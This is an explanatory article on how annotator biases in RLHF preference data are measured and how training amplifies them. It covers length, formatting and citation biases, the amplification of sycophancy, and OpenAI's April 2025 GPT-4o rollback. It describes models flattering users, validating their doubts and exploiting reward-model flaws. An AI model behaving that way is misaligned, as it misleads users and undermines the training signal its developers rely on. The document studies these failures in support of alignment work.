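# Annotator biases in preference data: finding them with inferred features and correcting them

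## Preference data and what counts as a bias in it

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two candidate responses (usually written by language models) and a label for the response that an annotator preferred. Developers use these records to teach a language model qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone, tact or a sensible level of detail. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its basic form in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Today developers combine RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Much of the resulting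 model's style comes from preference training, so a quirk in the annotators' choices can become a pattern in the model's responses.

### One record, from label to model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries. In one record, a user asks for stylish, elegant outfits for a formal event. The first response recommends timeless pieces, starting with a black tuxedo, white shirt and bow tie for men. The second opens with sustainability and suggests renting or thrift shopping. The annotator chose the first response. This record, reprinted in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven preference datasets, is the running example here.

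To learn from such a choice, developers need some assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that an annotator chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

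where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build it by adding a layer that outputs a single number to the fine-tuned language model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. On the outfit record, this raises the tuxedo answer's score and lowers the rental answer's, and the push is strongest when the network scores the rental answer higher.

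The language model in training, or policy $\pi$, then learns to write responses that score well without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{ref}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from $\pi_{ref}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. The penalty is included because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so $\beta$ also controls how much a small reward gap changes the policy. A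 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41, which multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 1.5 at $\beta=1$ and by about 58 at $\beta=0.1$.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the closed form around and write the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{ref})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

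$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In practice, DPO training is ordinary classification on a fixed set of records, with no sampling from the model. How closely DPO matches RLHF is debatable, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the match as resting on an implicit assumption. The similarity that matters for auditing is that both methods fit the same labels under the same model of choice, so a fault in the labels affects both.

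Online preference learning repeats the process in rounds. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes rounds in which the previous round's policy generates two responses to each new prompt, a model judges which is better, and the policy is trained on the result. Iterative DPO uses an external reward model as the judge, while SPA uses the reward implicit in the policy's own probabilities. Kim and colleagues started with 10,000 labelled records, then used four batches of 5,000 prompts that had no human labels, so whatever the first labels rewarded shapes the later ones. *Drift* is the change during training in how often a model's responses show a given feature. In these experiments, the mix of features moved further from its starting point as the rounds went on, under both SPA and Iterative DPO.

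### Where skew gets in

*Skew* here means a systematic gap between what the labels reward and what the data were collected to reward, so whether data are skewed depends on their purpose. Votes for the funniest reply, for example, would be skewed if they were collected to train a medical assistant, but not if they were collected to train a joke writer.

Movva and colleagues split the origin of a dataset into three factors:

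$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A,r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A,r_B,p).$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two responses, and $y$ is the label. The prompts, the responses, or the labels can be skewed, and the remedy depends on which of them is.

In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points after adjustment for length. Movva and colleagues examined the records and found that the prompts were about formal wear, building a first website or the growth of remote work, where sustainability was irrelevant. A dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Each label is reasonable on its own, but the range of prompts on which the feature appeared could mislead a reward model. If sustainability only ever loses in the training data, the model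 may keep marking it down when somebody asks how to cut their household emissions.

The responses can bias preference data even when the prompts and annotators are sound. Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, others a secular one. If the model only produces secular answers, annotators can't express the first preference. The researchers sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models on everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response leaning towards traditional values, and 30% contained one leaning towards "survival" values (economic and physical security ahead of self-expression). People's preferences were far more varied. In a survey of 15,000 participants in five countries, substantial numbers preferred answers of each kind. Prompting a single model to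 write four responses with diverse values raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

Movva and colleagues call a feature that varies between the paired responses a *measurable preference*. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why this variation is necessary. Suppose the true reward includes a term $w \cdot f(y)$, where $f$ is how traditional an answer is and $w$ is how much annotators care about it. The probability of a choice depends on $w\,(f(y_1)-f(y_2))$, which is zero for any $w$ if both answers are equally traditional. Every value of $w$ then fits the data equally well, even with ten times as many annotators. The trained reward model will still score any traditional answer it is later given, but the labels had no part in setting that score.

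The features that vary between responses depend on how the responses were generated. Annotators for Community Alignment and for PRISM, an earlier dataset, were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for diverse values, which produced responses that differ much more in topic and content.

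Bias can also come from the labels. An *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts which response annotators chose. In data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two models, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found was for refusing the request, which lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In the records where this feature was strongest, voters chose between a correct refusal of a toxic request and an answer that often contained unsafe material, and they overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Since one response refused and the other didn't, the skew comes from the votes and not from a lack of variation in the responses. Annotators don't always prefer compliance, though. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic researchers built to train helpful and harmless assistants, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win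 rate by 14 points. The Arena votes are skewed for a developer who wants a safe assistant, but for many other features, deciding whether an expressed preference is an error takes a separate judgement.

### What a win rate above 50% can mean

Suppose responses with some feature win 60% of their comparisons. That win rate could result from a legitimate preference, an error that annotators share, disagreement between annotators, or random noise, and a developer would need to handle each of these quite differently.

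Sometimes annotators like a feature for a good reason. One Community Alignment annotator chose an itemised cycling route because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". The data were collected so that reward models could learn preferences like this one.

A shared error is a preference that most annotators have and that conflicts with the standard the data were meant to serve. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on answers from models with web search, gives a clear example. Users favoured answers with more citations, apparently whether or not the citations supported the claim. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones.

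How common such an error is depends on who does the labelling. *SciArena* (2025), which gathers votes on answers to scientific questions, found that its users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length also swayed them less, with a coefficient of 0.141 against 0.33 in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, judged by 102 researchers. With length and content held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered a response's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while the same increase in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8. Both effects are small, but among Search Arena's users, more citations had the opposite effect.

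An average win rate can completely hide disagreement between annotators. A 60% win rate might come from ten annotators who each slightly prefer the feature, or from six who always want it and four who never do. Bradley-Terry fits the same reward gap of 0.41 in both cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines such hidden differences by Borda count, even if the people running the training didn't choose that rule or don't know about it. Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how many rivals each voter ranks below it.

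Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. For example, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a MultiPref prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The researchers attributed over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. That share depends on their own reading of the examples, on which they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their other main finding, which doesn't depend on that reading, is that reward models scored the divided pairs about as decisively as the pairs on which annotators agreed.

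Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that annotators were careless. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, and their agreement was close to chance (an alpha of 0.070). Yet for six of the seven, overall choices matched their own ratings on some particular quality fairly closely, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.83. Their comments suggest that they noticed the same things but ranked them differently, with some putting narrative clarity first and others emotional immediacy.

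Measuring noise in the strict sense requires asking the same person the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten participants judged stored pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties and genuine changes of mind, people with a stable preference who vote against it one time in five would repeat their choice 68% of the time. Errors at that rate would reduce a true 70% win rate to an observed 62%, so noise mostly makes preferences look weaker, though in small samples it can also make them appear where none exist. A feature with no influence will be on the winning side in at least 55 of 100 comparisons a little under one time in five, but almost never in at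 least 5,500 of 10,000.

Repeat judgements expose noise, and several annotators per pair expose disagreement. Neither will catch an error that every annotator makes every time. Detecting such an error requires checking against an outside standard, for instance by opening the cited page to see whether it supports the claim.

### One label, many possible reasons

The two answers about the tuxedo differ in their attitude to sustainability, in whether they discuss style or how to acquire clothes, in how concretely they describe an outfit, and perhaps in whether they sound like a lecture. Any of these differences could have decided the annotator's choice. Kim and colleagues point out that a choice may depend on whichever feature was dominant for that annotator, but the binary label does not record which one it was. Hou and colleagues suggest that even the annotator may not know.

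Asking people for their reasons helps up to a point. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote explanations, and Movva and colleagues had a language model check 5,000 of them against four features that their method had inferred for each pair of responses without seeing the explanation. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the four features were picked at random from those absent in the pair. The match is incomplete in part because the explanations are often brief and people are not very good at describing their own reasoning.

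The alternative is to pool many records. If sustainability answers keep losing across thousands of varied pairs, the other differences between the answers tend to average out, unless they are correlated with the feature. An answer with more headings and lists is often longer too, for example, which makes it hard to tell from the data whether annotators prefer structure or length. Movva and colleagues therefore control for word count, and Hou and colleagues for length and unique content, but these controls can miss a confound that nobody thought of. A *feature label*, a statement that some feature is present or decided the choice, is therefore an inference from correlations whenever the annotator did not supply the reason. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features caused anyone's choice, and add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it did.

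## How a small skew in the labels grows during training

Annotators who choose the response with a given feature 55% of the time are close to indifferent to it. A policy trained on their labels can still show the feature in most of its responses, because the KL-penalised objective turns small differences in reward into much larger differences in probability.

### From a 55% win rate to a 65% frequency

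The optimal policy from the previous section, proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, follows from a short calculation. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each answer, $\pi(y)$, as a number to choose. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each answer gives

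$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log \pi_{ref}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the formula.

Now split the reward into $s(y) + c\,f(y)$, where $f$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, $c$ is the reward for having it, and $s$ covers everything else that annotators care about. Let $p$ be the feature's frequency under the reference policy and $p^*$ its frequency after training. If the feature is independent of $s$ under the reference policy, then $s$ boosts responses with and without the feature by the same average factor. That factor cancels, leaving

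$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{c/\beta}.$$

Suppose the feature appears in 20% of the reference policy's responses and wins 55% of its comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, $c = \ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2.

| Training | Odds multiplied by | Frequency, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One round, $\beta = 1$ | 1.2 | 23% |
| One round, $\beta = 0.1$ | 7.4 | 65% |
| One round, $\beta = 0.05$ | 55 | 93% |
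| Two rounds, $\beta = 0.1$, reference reset | 55 | 93% |

If the second round takes the first round's policy as its new reference, the penalty no longer counts how far the policy has already moved, and the odds go up by another factor of 7.4. In general, $n$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta/n$, which is why the last two rows match. A third round would bring the feature to 99%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that without a penalty, the policy always writes the single highest-scoring answer.

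These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the reward model has learned a gap of exactly 0.2, that training reaches the optimum, and that the new labels for the second round have the same skew as the old ones. The conversion from 55% to 0.2 also assumes that the paired responses are otherwise equally good. If their quality varies a lot, quality largely decides many comparisons regardless of the feature, so the same 55% corresponds to a stronger preference for the feature. If the quality gap has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, $c$ would have to be about 0.33, and one round at $\beta = 0.1$ would take the feature to 87%.

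### How closely real training follows the formula

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested this almost directly. They ended every response in a preference dataset with a signature whose first name was coded by both gender and race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, with a bias towards woman-coded and black-coded names that averaged about 1.0 in log-odds, equivalent to a 73% win rate between otherwise equal responses. The reference policy used each group of names about equally often. After DPO, a model with 0.5 billion parameters put a probability of 0.96 on woman-coded names and 0.99 on black-coded ones. The figures for an 8-billion-parameter model were almost the same.

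The drift is large, though probably well short of the theoretical optimum. In the smaller model, the odds of a woman-coded name rose about 27-fold. The formula gives that factor for $\beta$ near 0.3, but a factor of about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. Much of the limit on drift that people attribute to the KL penalty may come from early stopping.

The results were less clear when Ferrara and colleagues trained on real labels from MultiPref, using 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. Responses at least 1.5 times as long as their partner were preferred with log-odds of 0.99, and responses with Markdown formatting with log-odds of 0.98, so the skew toward each feature was about the same. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, but its rate of Markdown use rose only from 0.583 to 0.618, which is within the variation between training runs. The model had still learned the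 formatting preference, since the reward implicit in its probabilities predicted held-out labels better on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that didn't.

Two features with the same win rate drifted by very different amounts, so a win rate alone is a poor predictor of how much a policy will drift. The overlap between formatting and length may explain the difference. If part of Markdown's win rate is due to length, that part would be missing from the measured drift, because Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the Markdown rate for length.

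A skew can also grow in the reward model, before the policy is trained. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every pair containing lists from a preference dataset, then added a few hundred pairs, 0.7% of the data, in which the response with a list always won. On 200 test pairs that were identical except for the list, the reward model scored the version with the list higher 77.5% of the time, up from 51% without the added pairs. Since the other pairs contained no lists, the training data had no examples of a list losing. A feature's win rate in the pairs where it varies therefore matters more than its share of the whole dataset.

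Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then used biased reward models to train policies, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 for DPO and an initial 0.01 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If reward gaps are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.2 at $\beta = 0.01$ would multiply the odds of the higher-reward response by about half a billion at the optimum, so the KL penalty would barely limit the skew. Iterative DPO, with the reference updated each round, produced more bold text and lists than a single offline run that used the same total number of prompts. Resetting the reference, as in the calculation above, would produce this, but so would the fresh responses written in each round, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

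### What decides the direction of drift

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A response that agrees with the user may also be warmer or less accurate than one that corrects them, and annotators may care about those differences too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do without the assumption. For any behaviour $g$, and in the notation used so far (their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one), the change in its average level is

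$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

This follows because the new average is the old one with each response weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so subtracting the unweighted average leaves a covariance divided by a positive number. The sign of the covariance therefore determines whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. It becomes more common if the reference policy's responses that show it tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$, whether or not any annotator cared about the behaviour itself.

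For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the numerator becomes $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among responses with and without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. Training therefore has little sycophancy to amplify if the reference policy states the right answer regardless of the user's opinion.

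The same reward model can make a policy more or less sycophantic, depending on how strongly the penalty limits optimisation. When the penalty is strong, comparing $m_1$ with $m_0$ amounts to comparing average rewards, but when it is weak, a few very high-scoring responses can outweigh the rest. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while one in twenty corrections has a reward of 3 and the others have a reward of 0. If the reference policy agrees half the time, training at $\beta = 1$ raises agreement to 58%, while training at $\beta = 0.5$ cuts it to 26%.

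### The bias in annotators that creates the gap

Shapira and colleagues count a response as sycophantic when it endorses a false belief that the prompt signals. The relevant labels are those on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the belief and the other corrects it. For each prompt they define the bias

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right],$$

with the average taken over agreeing responses $y_1$ and correcting responses $y_0$. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, $B(x)$ equals the difference in average reward between agreement and correction. A positive $B(x)$ then means that sufficiently light optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic on that prompt.

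Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can win nearly all comparisons and still have the lower average reward, if a few agreeing responses lose badly enough. For example, if 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09. Yet even at $\beta = 1$, training on these rewards would increase agreement, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives the very low-reward responses almost no weight. In this example, $B$ predicts the direction of change correctly only when $\beta$ is above about 10, and training then barely changes the policy.

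If the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly, the theorem guarantees a positive reward gap only when $B$ exceeds a certain margin. Suppose that all win probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and that the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average. $B$ must then exceed 0.22. A bias of 0.2, the size in the first calculation, would fall just short, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the skew grows, though it might well grow anyway.

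An earlier analysis of preference data had found that people favour responses matching a user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may prefer agreement because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same amplification argument to biases that come from a rater's state rather than from agreement with the user.

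### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues experimented with factual questions that included a misleading hint from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses meant to support the user scored higher on average. The share was similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

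These reward models favoured correction on most prompts. But drift across all prompts also depends on the size of the gaps, so a minority of prompts with large gaps can outweigh the rest.

The researchers next split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The responses came from a model that had not been used to measure the gap. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A public model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

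This is good evidence for the second step of the argument, from reward to behaviour. The first step, from annotators to reward, rests on the theorems, since Shapira and colleagues never measured $B(x)$ in human labels. They acknowledge that the two instructions may have changed the tone of the responses as well as their position, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the 30–40% may therefore reflect a preference for encouraging answers.

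### The smallest correction that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues then ask for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, in KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does. There is exactly one, and a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response to such a prompt:

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}.$$

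When the feature is independent of the rest of the reward, as in the first calculation, $\lambda$ is 0.2, exactly the reward that the skewed labels had added. In the example with the superb corrections, $\lambda$ is 0.33 at $\beta = 1$ and zero at $\beta = 0.5$, where agreement was already falling. The penalty is the same for all agreeing responses to a prompt, so it doesn't change how they rank against each other. Estimating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, but Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts.

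The formula is hard to use in practice. It needs a detector for agreement, which is difficult to build when a response endorses a belief through tone or selective framing, and a policy under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief, since penalising all agreement would penalise the model for confirming true ones. The correction only stops sycophancy from increasing, so if the reference policy is sycophantic 40% of the time, the corrected one will be too. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the correction empirically, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

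For many other features, it's impossible to tell from the labels which preferences are biases. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a feature that really makes responses better can't be distinguished, using votes, from one that every annotator overrates by the same amount. Annotators make identical choices in both cases, but treating the preference as quality multiplies the feature's odds in the trained policy by $e^{c/\beta}$, while treating it as bias leaves the odds unchanged.

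### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it wrote that the model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

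In its second post, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, which had probably amplified the shift.

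A made-up example shows how changing the weights could do this even if both signals stay the same. The primary signal scores flattering responses 0.2 lower than others, and the user signal scores them 0.6 higher. With 20% of the weight on the user signal, flattery has a net reward of −0.04, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its odds fall by a third. With 40%, the net reward is +0.12 and the odds more than triple.

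OpenAI's explanation fits this mechanism, but the incident is weak evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI shipped several changes at once and called its diagnosis an "early assessment". Its posts give no win rate for agreeable responses, no weights for the signals, and no results from training without the new signal. Users also rate one response at a time, so the Bradley-Terry argument about mixed pairs doesn't apply directly, although the covariance result holds for any reward. The ratings do come from the people who wrote the prompts, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophancy. In a comment collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

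OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and its offline evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but a small A/B test suggested that users liked it, and the company released it. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users' approval was skewed towards agreement, the extra sycophancy would have looked like an improvement in these tests.

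## Measuring biases that are already suspected

The simplest audit of preference data tests for a suspected bias, such as annotators favouring long answers. The auditor measures the length of both responses in every pair and checks how well the difference predicts which response the annotator chose. Researchers have tested length, formatting, assertiveness and agreement with the user this way. The main difficulty is ruling out other explanations for the result.

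### From a suspicion to a win rate

Let $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ be the two responses' scores on the suspected feature, and let $g_1, g_2, \dots$ be other properties to hold constant, such as word count. The auditor fits a logistic regression to the labels:

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)} = w\,\big(f(A)-f(B)\big)+\sum_k v_k\,\big(g_k(A)-g_k(B)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of named features in place of the hidden reward, so $w$ is on the same scale as the reward gaps in the previous section. A constant term can account for any preference for the response that appears first.

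If two responses differ by one unit of the feature and match on all the controls, the one with more of the feature wins with probability $\sigma(w)$. A coefficient of 0.24 therefore means a 56% win rate. Near 50%, each 0.04 in the coefficient adds about one percentage point. The effect is smaller when other differences already favour one response, so the same 0.24 raises an 80% chance to just under 84%. The coefficient also depends on the feature's units, so a coefficient per word will look tiny beside one for whether the response contains a list.

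People who score features find it hard to separate one quality from another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed crowdworkers answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the instructions asked them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. If a poor overall impression lowers every score, all the features will predict the choice in a regression. Scoring with a language model avoids this problem, though the model makes other mistakes.

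### Bullet points or length?

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response uses bullet points, and the bulleted response is the longer one in 800 of them. Annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time and don't care about bullets. The bulleted response then wins 480 of the 800 pairs where it is longer and 80 of the 200 where it is shorter, for a total of 560 wins, or 56%.

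A regression without controls would give bullets a coefficient of 0.24, nearly four standard errors from zero. More data would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. The fix is to add a control that is +1 when the bulleted response is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The bulleted response wins 60% of comparisons in the first group and 40% in the second, so $w+v=0.405$ and $w-v=-0.405$. This gives $w=0$ for bullets and $v=0.405$ for length, so length accounts for the whole effect.

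This works only because the data contain enough short bulleted answers. With 20 instead of 200, the 95% interval for $w$ would run from about −0.45 to 0.45, which corresponds to win rates from 39% to 61%.

Controlling for length can also remove part of the effect being measured. Turning a paragraph into bullets may make it longer, for example, and the extra length is then part of the effect of using bullets. The controlled estimate shows whether annotators like bullets apart from their length. A developer who wants to know whether training will produce more bullets may care more about the uncontrolled estimate, because a model's drift toward a feature also depends on what that feature is correlated with.

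### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) used the simplest version of the test, counting how often the preferred answer was the longer one, with no controls. The share was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% in a set of Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes. It was 63.1% in RLCD, but those labels are synthetic because a model wrote the better and worse answers under different instructions.

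Reward models trained on these labels depended on length much more than one would expect from the percentages. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the strongest correlation even though its labels were the least imbalanced. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. On WebGPT, the reward model matched only 61.5% of held-out labels, so the labels may have contained little besides length that it could learn easily.

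Training a policy with PPO against the WebGPT reward model increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit.

Some of the preference for length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can hold more information. The raw 55.7% doesn't show how much of it is. The researchers also trained a policy with a reward based only on a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. However, simulated annotators judged these comparisons, and they may well favour long answers too.

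### Formatting, and the growing list at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry strength for each one to users' votes. If voters like long, heavily formatted answers, a model can climb the ranking by writing them. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) adds four style terms to the regression to try to remove this advantage: length in tokens, and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Each term is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then normalised. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

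| Style terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The second column shows a pattern close to the bullet-point example. Without controlling for length, one normalised unit of lists corresponds to a 52.8% win rate between equally strong models. Controlling for length reduces this to 50.8%, so most of the apparent preference for lists overlaps with the preference for length, which itself corresponds to a win rate of about 56%.

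After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true order of quality. LMSYS pointed out that its analysis was observational, and that reasoning step by step through a problem could make an answer both longer and better. In that case, the length term would take away credit the model had earned.

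The site, now called Arena, has kept adding terms. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji counts and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, with the same warning that unobserved confounders might remain. In 2026 the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. In these votes, people favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one they had already been talking to. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 12 May 2026 the site added a term for each bias to its text, vision, search and document rankings. The ranking code is available as an open-source package called Arena-Rank.

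### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because a program can't count it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer 24 questions about each of 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or more in line with the user's stated beliefs. The researchers coded each answer as +1 or −1, or 0 for a tie, and used a Bayesian logistic regression to predict the human choice from all the answers at once.

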